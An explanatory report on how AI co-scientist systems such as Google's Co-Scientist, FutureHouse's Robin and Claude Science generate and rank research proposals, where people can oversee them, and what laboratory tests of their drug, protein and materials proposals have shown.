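# Oversight of AI co-scientists in biology, chemistry and materials research

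## How an AI co-scientist produces a research proposal

An AI co-scientist is an AI system that takes a research goal written in ordinary language and returns proposals for people to consider, which may be hypotheses, drug candidates, new materials or plans for experiments. Google, the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse and the AI company Anthropic have built systems that do some or all of this, and most of the published uses so far are in biology and medicine. The systems produce long proposals quickly, but checking them takes people, money and laboratory time. Some proposals could also be misused to cause harm, so laboratories and funders have to decide who checks them, who approves them and who is responsible for the result. Those decisions depend on how the system turns a research goal into a proposal.

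### One run, from goal to ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Google's Co-Scientist system with requests about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. In a three-sentence request, a scientist asked for a new hypothesis about the cause of ALS, a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. The hypothesis had to involve phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups) of a protein in the nuclear pore, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell.

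The software turned this request into a short plan that listed novelty and feasibility as the qualities to look for and correctness as a constraint. It then wrote hypotheses. One was that stress inside the cell chemically alters two pore proteins, which then hold on to a third protein called TDP-43, and that the trapped TDP-43 disrupts traffic in and out of the nucleus. This hypothesis came with an experimental design that used motor neurons grown from the stem cells of patients and healthy people.

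Other parts of the system then criticised the idea. A novelty review found earlier reports of TDP-43 faults and transport defects in ALS, but no earlier claim that altered pore proteins start the process. A second review criticised the hypothesis for not explaining why motor neurons should suffer more than other cells. The system then compared the hypothesis with a rival by simulating a debate among three "experts", and chose it over the rival. After many such comparisons, a scientist gets a ranked list of hypotheses and a research overview, which in the ALS case grouped the ideas under headings such as mitochondrial damage and faulty RNA processing. Gottweis and colleagues present these stages as abbreviated excerpts, with slight changes in the wording of the goal, and warn that the example may contain errors.

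A run takes little of the scientist's time. In a project on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, a clinician spent under an hour writing the goal, and experts spent about three hours reviewing the output and choosing what to test. The computing can take longer, and took two days in a run on how genetic elements move between bacterial species.

### Language models, agents and tools

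A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. This training lets it summarise papers and construct arguments, but also write false statements as fluently as true ones.

An agent is an LLM run in a loop. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in chemistry, describes the model as a controller that interprets a goal, breaks it into actions, carries one out, observes the result and revises the plan. The model usually acts through tools, which are other software or equipment it can call. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists as tools web search, two databases (ChEMBL for drug-like molecules and UniProt for proteins) and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Google is still testing the use of AlphaFold as a tool in selected collaborations.

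A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents. In the published version of Co-Scientist, every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 family of models, and the agents differed mainly in their instructions. The agent that reviews a hypothesis can therefore miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it.

### The parts of Co-Scientist

A supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan, keeps a queue of tasks and assigns each task to one of six specialised agents. In the program outline that Gottweis and colleagues published, a new hypothesis triggers a review and then enters a tournament. If the queue runs empty, the supervisor schedules more matches, and if quality has stopped improving, it requests new versions of the best ideas. The loop ends when the system reaches a preset number of ideas or of matches per idea, regardless of whether the ideas are right.

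The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers and builds on its summaries of them, or simulates a discussion among experts that starts with three hypotheses and refines them over several turns. It can also look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true.

The reflection agent reviews hypotheses in stages. It first does a quick review, without a search, to discard ideas with obvious flaws. A full review then searches the literature, and a deeper one breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and assesses each one. To test the effect of searching, Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas from recently posted papers, which a search should expose as already known. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web access and 2.38 with it. But the system relies on open-access literature, so it can miss earlier work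 behind a paywall, and it has little access to the failed experiments that scientists seldom publish.

The ranking agent runs the tournament. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system remove duplicates and pair similar ones in the tournament. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses. Each result enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and never overwrites the originals, so a bad revision cannot erase a good hypothesis.

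The meta-review agent reads all the reviews and debates, identifies recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions, without retraining the underlying model. For example, if nine in ten reviews include the criticism that a proposed ALS drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain, the agent adds an instruction to check for this problem from then on. The same agent writes the final overview and can format it as a page of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health.

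A finished proposal reads much like the work of a competent specialist, but it can present predictions as findings. One leukaemia proposal concerned KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein involved in cellular stress. It states in the present tense that KIRA6 "selectively inhibits proliferation" of a particular line of leukaemia cells, although the laboratory had yet to test this. The system's own review, later in the proposal, rates most of the underlying assumptions "plausible" and the drug's safety "unknown". Someone who reads only the description of the mechanism will therefore get a much firmer impression than someone who also reads the review.

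### What the Elo rating measures

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each contestant has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the score that each should expect from a match, where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. In the standard chess form, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual result and K is a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating.

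Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with an Elo rating of 1200. If a new hypothesis, B, is compared with A, which is rated 1300, the Elo formula gives A an expected score of about 0.64 and B about 0.36. With K set to 32, a common value in chess, A gains about 11.5 points if it wins, and B loses the same number. If B wins, it gains about 20.5 points and A loses the same number, which leaves B near 1220 and A near 1280. Over many matches, hypotheses that keep winning move to the top of the ranking.

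Co-Scientist's language model compares two hypotheses, along with their earlier reviews, and picks the winner. For highly rated hypotheses, it writes out a debate of several turns before choosing; for the rest, it makes a single comparison. The resulting rating uses no experimental results, and Gottweis and colleagues describe it as "auto-evaluated and not based on independent ground truth". The rating is also relative, because points pass from losers to winners, so even a pool made up entirely of wrong hypotheses would have a top-rated one.

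The model also compares hypotheses on grounds other than whether they are likely to be true. In the ALS debate, the rival idea was that a cellular stress response triggers the disease instead of reacting to it. One simulated expert preferred the nuclear-pore hypothesis partly because its experiments were standard and the necessary antibodies were commercially available. Such practical advantages are a sensible reason to test a hypothesis first, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

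There is some evidence that the ratings track correctness. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. But those questions have settled answers. Gottweis and colleagues also tested the reviews that feed the tournament on hypotheses drawn from recent papers, and these reviews only weakly separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. A correct idea had a 52.1% chance of outscoring an incorrect one in ordinary full reviews and a 59.7% chance in reviews guided by the meta-review agent, compared with 50% for random scoring.

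The same caution applies to the finding that ideas improve with more computing time. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher Elo ratings than early ones. But these ratings reflect the model's own judgments, and only laboratory tests can show whether the later hypotheses are more often correct.

### Robin, Claude Science and self-driving laboratories

FutureHouse's system, Robin, proposes experiments and also analyses their results. In *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the system starts with only the name of a disease. It proposes ten possible mechanisms, ranks laboratory tests to probe them, and suggests thirty drugs to try in the top-ranked test. Two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, supply short and long reports, and an LLM judges the drugs in pairs. People choose which drugs to test, run the experiments, and upload the data to a third agent, Finch.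 Because Finch's results vary from run to run, it can analyse the same data ten times and look for a consensus. Robin uses the findings in its next round of suggestions. Co-Scientist stops at the proposal, though its developers name a link to automated laboratories as a future aim.

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 add-on skills and connectors to scientific software and databases, plus a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. Much of Claude Science's work is data analysis and writing, but it acts as a co-scientist when it proposes what to test. Manifold Bio, a drug-design company, used it to nominate the targets for its latest experiments. Claude Science keeps the code, computing environment and full message history with each figure. This history can form part of a provenance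 record, a log of which person or system contributed each idea, source, decision and result.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The software need not be an LLM, and it may search only a narrow space, such as the proportions of a mixture. Unlike in other laboratories, a result can lead to the next experiment without anyone intervening. Developers are now starting to connect general-purpose AI to this equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification through which AI agents can operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) connects the standard to a June plan for the company's models to run scientific workflows as well as help plan them. Forlini (2026) pictured microscopes that search for a type of molecule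 around the clock with no human present. The standard went to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, so for now such use is mostly an intention.

Google's Co-Scientist is sometimes confused with Coscientist, a chemistry system that Boiko and colleagues presented in 2023. Coscientist ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, searched the web and technical documents, wrote code and sent instructions directly to laboratory hardware. Google's system covers many fields, focuses on generating ideas and leaves laboratory work to people.

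### Where a person can step in

A project passes through six stages at which somebody can stop or redirect it. Different bodies have that power at each stage.

| Stage | What people decide | Who can stop or change the project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to ask, and within what limits | The laboratory; the funder, through what it pays for; the developer, whose software can refuse a request |
| Proposal | Which outputs to keep, correct or discard | The laboratory; the developer, which can withhold an output |
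| Choice of experiment | Which test to run, with what materials and controls | The laboratory; the institution, through its safety and ethics committees; the funder |
| Purchase of materials | What to order, and from whom | The supplier, which can query or refuse an order; the institution; the state, through licences and export rules |
| Experiment | Whether to start, continue or halt | The laboratory; the institution; the state, through safety law and inspection |
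| Publication | What to disclose, and whom to name as author | The laboratory; the institution; the journal; the funder, through grant terms; the state, where the law restricts information |

No outside body sees the whole process. A developer can read the goal and the proposal but usually learns nothing about the experiment. A supplier knows what the laboratory ordered but seldom why. Journal editors see nearly everything, but only months after the work is over. Only the laboratory is present throughout, so it is hard for anyone else to make its decisions for it.

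Laboratories differ in how closely they follow the software's proposals. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five entries on Robin's list, so the software's ranking largely settled the choice of drug. They changed the test, however, using fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested, because the beads were available. In the leukaemia project, oncologists read Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked candidates and picked five using their own criteria, such as effects on several disease pathways at once. Both projects had a human in the loop, but the oncologists exercised more judgement over which drugs to test.

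Scientists can also narrow the goal, add their own reviews or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament while Co-Scientist is running. Google DeepMind makes users responsible for any decisions they base on the results.

### Autonomy, counted in stages

For oversight, autonomy means the number of steps a system takes before a person must approve the next one, where each of the six stages is a step. Co-Scientist may run thousands of internal operations in one session, but it only takes a project from goal to proposal before it must wait for a person. Robin also waits after the proposal, then analyses the data and drafts the next proposal once people have run the experiment. A self-driving laboratory can make a proposal, choose an experiment and run it, and repeat this cycle many times with only the materials people have loaded.

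Ghareeb and colleagues call Robin's approach "semi-autonomous" and also describe Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate. Judged by stages, "semi-autonomous" is the accurate description, because people picked the drugs and carried out every experiment. According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the Google and FutureHouse teams both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. An overseer still needs to know at which stage the scientist is involved and what power they have to refuse.

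Li and colleagues offer a compatible scale for chemistry agents, based on the outermost feedback loop each system can close without mandatory human intervention. Level 1 covers assistants and fixed workflows. A level 2 system revises its own work in response to computed results, and a level 3 system does so in response to physical experiments. A level 4 system would set the scientific agenda. Co-Scientist would fall at level 2, and a self-driving laboratory that adapts to its own measurements would fall at level 3. The scale leaves out purchasing and publication, where outside bodies have most of their power, so it cannot replace the list of stages.

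### Why the field of research matters

The same degree of autonomy carries different risks in biology, chemistry and materials research, because the fields differ in how quickly a test can expose a mistake and what harm it can cause.

In biology, first results often come quickly, but final ones take much longer. Robin's cell test exposed cells to a drug for one hour and to the beads for three, and the leukaemia tests required 48 to 96 hours of drug exposure. Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years of animal studies and clinical trials, and success in a dish does not guarantee success there. In chemistry, an instrument can often show within minutes whether a reaction has worked, though making the starting compounds may take weeks. Li and colleagues point out that feedback in molecular research ranges from computed scores, which take few resources, to simulations and physical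 measurements, and that these sources differ in the resources they need and in their uncertainty. In materials research, a computer can estimate whether a crystal should be stable long before anyone makes it, but the synthesis may need days in a furnace, and learning whether a battery material lasts takes months of use.

The hazards differ by field. Some biological agents multiply and spread from person to person, so a small sample can cause widespread harm far from the laboratory. Chemicals do not reproduce, and their danger depends heavily on quantity, but a toxic or explosive product can injure people before anyone has interpreted the result. Many materials projects carry more familiar workplace risks, such as fire, solvents and fine dust, although some products have military uses. A robot that mixes harmless dyes overnight without supervision may waste some dye if it fails, so its good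 record does not show that a robot handling live pathogens could also work unsupervised.

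## What laboratory tests have shown about AI proposals

Researchers have run few laboratory tests of AI proposals so far. The papers that introduced Co-Scientist and Robin cover a total of 33 candidate drugs, drug combinations and drug targets, all tested only in cells or small clumps of laboratory-grown tissue. Tests of designed proteins and inorganic crystals have been larger, because contract laboratories and robots can make many samples at once. Developers and journalists tend to call all these results discoveries, though the results support very different claims.

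### Four claims about a proposal

A proposal is plausible if it fits existing knowledge well enough to be worth testing, which experts can judge by reading it. It is new if nobody has reported it before, and checking this takes a literature search and some agreement on what counts as the same idea. Showing that it works in the laboratory requires an experiment in cells, a test tube or a furnace. Showing that it works in use requires evidence from its intended setting, such as patients for a drug or a working battery for a battery material.

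Whether a proposal is new is independent of whether it works. A drug that doctors have already tried in patients can still kill leukaemia cells in a dish, and a compound that nobody has made before may be useless. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) uses "claim drift" to mean moving from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it doesn't. According to Li, a selected cell test can support a co-scientist's hypothesis under the conditions of that test, but can't establish a therapy or a general biological mechanism.

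### Leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues ran most of Co-Scientist's laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, after a search that began with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. They used four leukaemia cell lines from different subtypes, plus a non-cancerous line, TK6, as a control. For each drug they estimated the IC50, the concentration that halves cell growth. A low IC50 means a potent drug, and a useful cancer drug should have a much lower IC50 in cancer cells than in healthy ones.

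Oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top thirty. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, and a much higher one in TK6. Doctors had already tried it against leukaemia in a phase II trial, where on its own it did little for patients with heavily treated, RAS-mutant disease. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment. The cell tests show that the drug acts on leukaemia cells, but not whether giving it earlier would help patients.

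For the next round, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence (results from cells or animals) of working against this leukaemia. They describe this round as a test of what the system could propose "without oversight", although experts again reviewed the list and chose three candidates to test. Two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on the MOLM-13 cell line. The third, KIRA6, was active, but its activity varied greatly depending on the cells.

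| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Compared with the control line |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | Slightly lower |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | Nearly 5 times higher |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | Nearly 10 times higher |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control, which they call a potential therapeutic window. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, however, KIRA6 needed a higher dose to slow the leukaemia cells than to slow the healthy ones. They suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemias such as KG-1a, a reasonable hypothesis that rests here on one cell line. The table also weakens the case against nanvuranlat and leflunomide, because KIRA6 would have looked poor too if it had been tested only on MOLM-13.

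Co-Scientist reasonably rated its own KIRA6 proposal as moderately novel. According to its review, other researchers had already targeted the same protein, IRE1α, in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6.

The team then tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, looking for synergy, where drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. In MOLM-13 cells, five combinations were synergistic, one gave mixed results that changed with the dose, and one showed no synergy. In KG-1a cells, three were synergistic, two gave mixed results, and two showed no synergy. Six of the seven were synergistic in at least one cell line, but only two were synergistic in both: palbociclib with selinexor, and a three-drug mixture that also included selinexor.

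Gottweis and colleagues also asked Co-Scientist which patients might benefit from binimetinib. It suggested frail, heavily treated patients, on the grounds that the body breaks the drug down by a route that avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal medicines. The reasoning about interactions may well be right, but the earlier trial had found little benefit in heavily treated patients. This second proposal also contradicts the first, which was to use the drug before other treatments, and without a clinical test both are only plausible.

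### Liver fibrosis and the expert ratings

Co-Scientist's other drug test concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The goal was to find epigenetic targets, which are proteins that control how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence. Experts selected three top-ranked targets, and the researchers tested drugs against them in liver organoids, miniature tissues grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the three reduced signs of fibrosis without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

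An organoid reproduces more of the liver's behaviour than a single cell line does, so this is somewhat stronger evidence than the leukaemia results. It is still a laboratory test, and of only three targets. (In a third project, on gene transfer between bacteria, Co-Scientist arrived at a finding that researchers had made but not yet published, which matters more for credit than for success rates.)

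Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rate proposals without running any experiments. The experts compared Co-Scientist with three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1) on 11 research goals. They ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

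The AI co-scientist's lead in the ranking was small. When judges rank four systems without ties, the average rank is always 2.5, so its score of 2.36 was only slightly better than the middle, and eleven goals are too few to make much of that gap. The raters had also set the goals. They knew the subject well, but they may have favoured answers that matched their expectations. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the ratings are subjective and that the study is too small for reliable conclusions. At best, the ratings support the claims that the proposals were plausible and seemed new to people in the field.

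### Robin's candidate for an eye disease

Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to look for drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris by engulfing it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed treating the disease by making these cells engulf more debris.

The five drug treatments in the first test included Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It increased phagocytosis, and a human analysis of the same data agreed with Robin's. However, a paper in Robin's literature search had already described this effect in cells from human donors. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on or off. The team did this and found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Ghareeb and colleagues present *ABCA1* as a possible new drug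 target but add that further work is needed to show whether the changes are specific to Y-27632.

Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control in the analysis by Finch, Robin's data agent, but 1.75-fold in the human analysis. The main account of the result uses the larger figure. The measurement depends on choices about which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that human scientists also differ in these choices.

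The ripasudil result therefore supports the claim that a drug worked in a cell test, and a narrow claim of novelty. Others had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues claim novelty for using them against the dry form to increase phagocytosis. The cells engulfed beads, not real debris from the eye, and comparing ripasudil properly with Y-27632 would take more doses and longer exposure. The 2025 preprint's summary nonetheless describes ripasudil as "a novel treatment", which is a clear case of claim drift. Nature Asia is more careful in its account of the 2026 journal versions, noting that both the Robin and the Co-Scientist drugs still need preclinical and clinical testing.

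### Proteins designed by Claude

The largest recent test in biology had far more candidates and much less human selection. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target this way. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, ran existing protein-design software, chose where on each target the minibinders should attach, and picked the final designs. People approved requests for things like network access, fixed technical problems and ordered the designs, but gave no scientific guidance after the initial prompt.

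Of the 1,320 designs tested, 354 (26.8%) bound their targets. Anthropic puts the usual hit rate in current protein-design campaigns at 10% to 15%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. When the models worked on all targets at once, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. When Mythos Preview worked on each target separately, its rate rose to 35.1%.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv did not know which model had produced each design, and it measured binding in duplicate at five concentrations. These precautions were useful because Anthropic was testing its own product. Adaptyv sells this kind of testing and so has an interest in its success, but Anthropic has released the prompts and experimental data for others to check.

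The count of 14 targets out of 15 is less impressive than it sounds, because for most targets Claude had many attempts and needed only one success. If each of 90 independent designs had a 5% chance of binding, the chance of at least one binder would be about 99%. The hit rate for individual designs is more informative, and it varied from 0% to 90% between targets. None of 90 designs demonstrably bound maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, although one gave a weak signal. Anthropic disclosed that it left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the data were inconclusive, which seems fair.

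Claude's protein designs have compared well with those of human designers. Against RBX1, a protein involved in breaking down other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when the model was given only that target, compared with 3.7% of entries in a public competition. Claude's best binder beat the winner in five of the six competitions that Adaptyv compared, all except the one for Nipah virus. The comparison is imperfect because the entrants varied in skill, while Claude could use up to 2,500 hours of processing on high-end chips for a single target. Many of the targets were also standard benchmarks with published results that Claude could read. Anthropic included two newer targets to reduce this advantage. For one of them, 15-PGDH, Claude's best design bound about fifty times more tightly than the best earlier design.

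Claude's instructions required it to check that its designs were original, so the campaign supports the claim that Claude produced new proteins that work in a binding test. Adaptyv calls them "not real therapeutics" and says the remaining steps are to show that the proteins can be manufactured and stay stable, that binding has the intended effect in living cells, that they work in realistic tissue models, and finally that they are safe and effective in patients.

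### The A-Lab dispute

In materials research, a dispute over a self-driving laboratory was about what counts as new. In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders and software interpreted the products. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. A-Lab isn't an AI co-scientist in the strict sense because it does not take research goals in ordinary language, but its software did decide what each experiment had produced and whether to try again.

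A-Lab used powder X-ray diffraction to identify its products. X-rays scatter from the powder in a pattern of peaks set by how the atoms are arranged, and software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. But two arrangements can give almost the same pattern. The predictions behind A-Lab's targets placed every element at its own position in the crystal, whereas in a furnace, similar elements often mix at random over the same positions. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and the disordered version may be a compound they have known for decades.

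Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and found at least one of four faults in 35 of them. In 24, there was no evidence that the elements had taken up the predicted ordered positions. In 18, the structural model fitted the measured X-ray pattern very poorly. In eight, the A-Lab team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one. Three were already in the standard database of known crystals. Five of the supposedly new materials were probably known relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

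Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. Ceder had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023, with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this re-analysis. The corrected figure is 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

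The correction settles the argument about novelty largely in the critics' favour, but the two sides still count successes differently. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the targets. Leeman and colleagues would regard many of those as different materials from the predicted ones. A-Lab showed that a robotic laboratory can plan and carry out many syntheses with little help, but not that it can discover new materials at the rate first reported.

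### GNoME and later tests of predicted crystals

A second dispute concerned GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that predicts crystal structures. Critics of GNoME questioned a list of computationally predicted candidates, whereas critics of A-Lab questioned physical samples. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore discusses the two disputes separately.

Programs such as GNoME estimate a crystal's energy and predict that the crystal is stable if no competing compound, or mixture of compounds, made from the same elements has lower energy. In November 2023, Google announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (404 Media) quotes the company's claim that the discovery was equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge.

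Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and matched every one to a known crystal structure, usually after allowing for similar elements to mix. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that they considered impractical for new materials. A general cause of error, they wrote, is that the energy calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where ordered structures look favourable, whereas heat during synthesis usually favours disorder.

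Ten entries are a tiny sample, and a familiar structure with a different mix of elements can still be a new compound. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves called one such prediction impressive. But later work has supported their main concern. According to *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), recent predictive studies suggest most GNoME structures are prone to this kind of disorder.

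Laboratory tests give a better idea of how often predicted crystals can be made. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) started with 4.4 million structures from GNoME and two other databases. They narrowed these to 80 using a model that predicts which compounds a laboratory can make, a web-searching language model and their own judgement, then chose 24 with compatible recipes. Eight samples stuck to their containers and could not be analysed. Seven of the other 16 matched the target, for a published success rate of 44%, or 29% if all 24 attempts are counted. Most of the seven were not new, even though the team had tried to screen out known compounds. One target that seemed new made up only 3.3% of its sample.

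Di Gianluca and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a compound as a success only if it formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before. They attempted 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Three met the standard, or about 9%. A fourth formed a new structure that differed from the predicted one, and ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure. The 9% is not a general success rate for AI proposals, because none of the 34 came from GNoME or an AI co-scientist, and a compound that fails to form in an arc furnace might form by another method. The tests do show that predictions of stability can yield few new materials in the laboratory.

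Success rates depend heavily on the choice of targets. In earlier work that Di Gianluca and colleagues review, one team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family. Another team looked for sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known three-element compounds, and none of its 15 candidates formed.

Confirming that a new crystal exists does not show that it is useful. Battery research offers evidence closer to practical use. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a project in which software screened 224 fast-charging schedules in 16 days by predicting battery life from early charging cycles, and the researchers then validated the results. The software optimised how to charge an existing battery, which is a much narrower task than proposing a new material.

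### Success rates when nobody preselects

The drug tests don't show how often a co-scientist's unfiltered proposals work. In the first leukaemia round, oncologists tested five of thirty candidates and found three active. Because they chose the five they considered most promising, the rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 25 would have worked, to 93%, if all of them would have. Even for candidates chosen in the same way, three successes out of five are compatible with a long-run rate of about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval).

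The leukaemia tests also had no comparison group. Every drug came from Co-Scientist, so the results can't show whether the oncologists would have done as well with their own list, or whether three in five is unusual for approved drugs that already have some supporting evidence. The protein campaign's success rate is easier to judge because Anthropic published its failures along with its successes, but people still chose the targets.

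Unpublished failures can make success rates look better than they are. Suppose that many laboratories each test five proposals, that each proposal has a 10% chance of working, and that laboratories publish only if at least one works. About 41% of the laboratories would publish, and their papers would show an average success rate of about 24%. Even if every paper were accurate, readers would believe the proposals worked more than twice as often as they did. Prein and colleagues did report failures of a kind that is rarely reported. Before their main test, they tried nine candidates from an earlier version of their model, and none formed.

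A more informative trial would take proposals at random from the top and bottom of a co-scientist's ranking, mix them with proposals from human experts, and have a laboratory test them all without knowing which were which. If the researchers published every result, others could see how much the system's ranking added and how much came from the people choosing among its ideas. The trial would need to be repeated as models change. The published Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, so neither set of results measures what a system built on a late-2026 model can do.

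## The work of checking AI proposals

Someone has to check every AI proposal that a laboratory takes seriously. The verification burden is the expert time, money and laboratory capacity needed for this checking, which has three parts. Checking sources means finding out whether the cited papers and data exist, are complete and support the claims. Checking reasoning and analysis means rerunning the calculations and deciding whether the conclusion follows. Experimental confirmation means physically testing the proposal.

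A careful student or a well-designed program can check many sources. Judging the reasoning usually takes a specialist, and an experiment also takes materials, equipment and often weeks of waiting. It makes sense to do the easier checks early, since an hour spent discovering that a key reference is about something else can save a month of lab work.

### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, sets out the argument that AI has made ideas cheap but left tests slow. It runs roughly as follows:

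1. AI agents produce hypotheses and candidate solutions in large numbers and at low cost.
2. In most sciences, people still have to test these ideas physically. Cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, even in an automated laboratory.
3. Agents do not yet speed up testing as much as they speed up the search for ideas.
4. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities where they run experiments.
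5. The shortage of testing capacity will therefore get worse, and governments should pay for more of it.

The claim that ideas take little effort to generate is well supported. In the leukaemia project, less than an hour of writing by a clinician led to thirty ranked drugs. The claim that tests are slow also has support from outside the company. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative.

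More ideas may not make the shortage worse. Google DeepMind itself observes that most scientists already have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which to pursue. A laboratory that can test five compounds a month will test five whether its list has 30 entries or 3,000. A longer list mainly makes choosing harder. A system that ranks its proposals well could even ease the shortage, because the same five tests would produce more successes. The essay's best example is the liver fibrosis project led by Gary Peltz at Stanford, in which two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked and neither of Peltz's two did. But if exactly two of the five were going to work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance alone.

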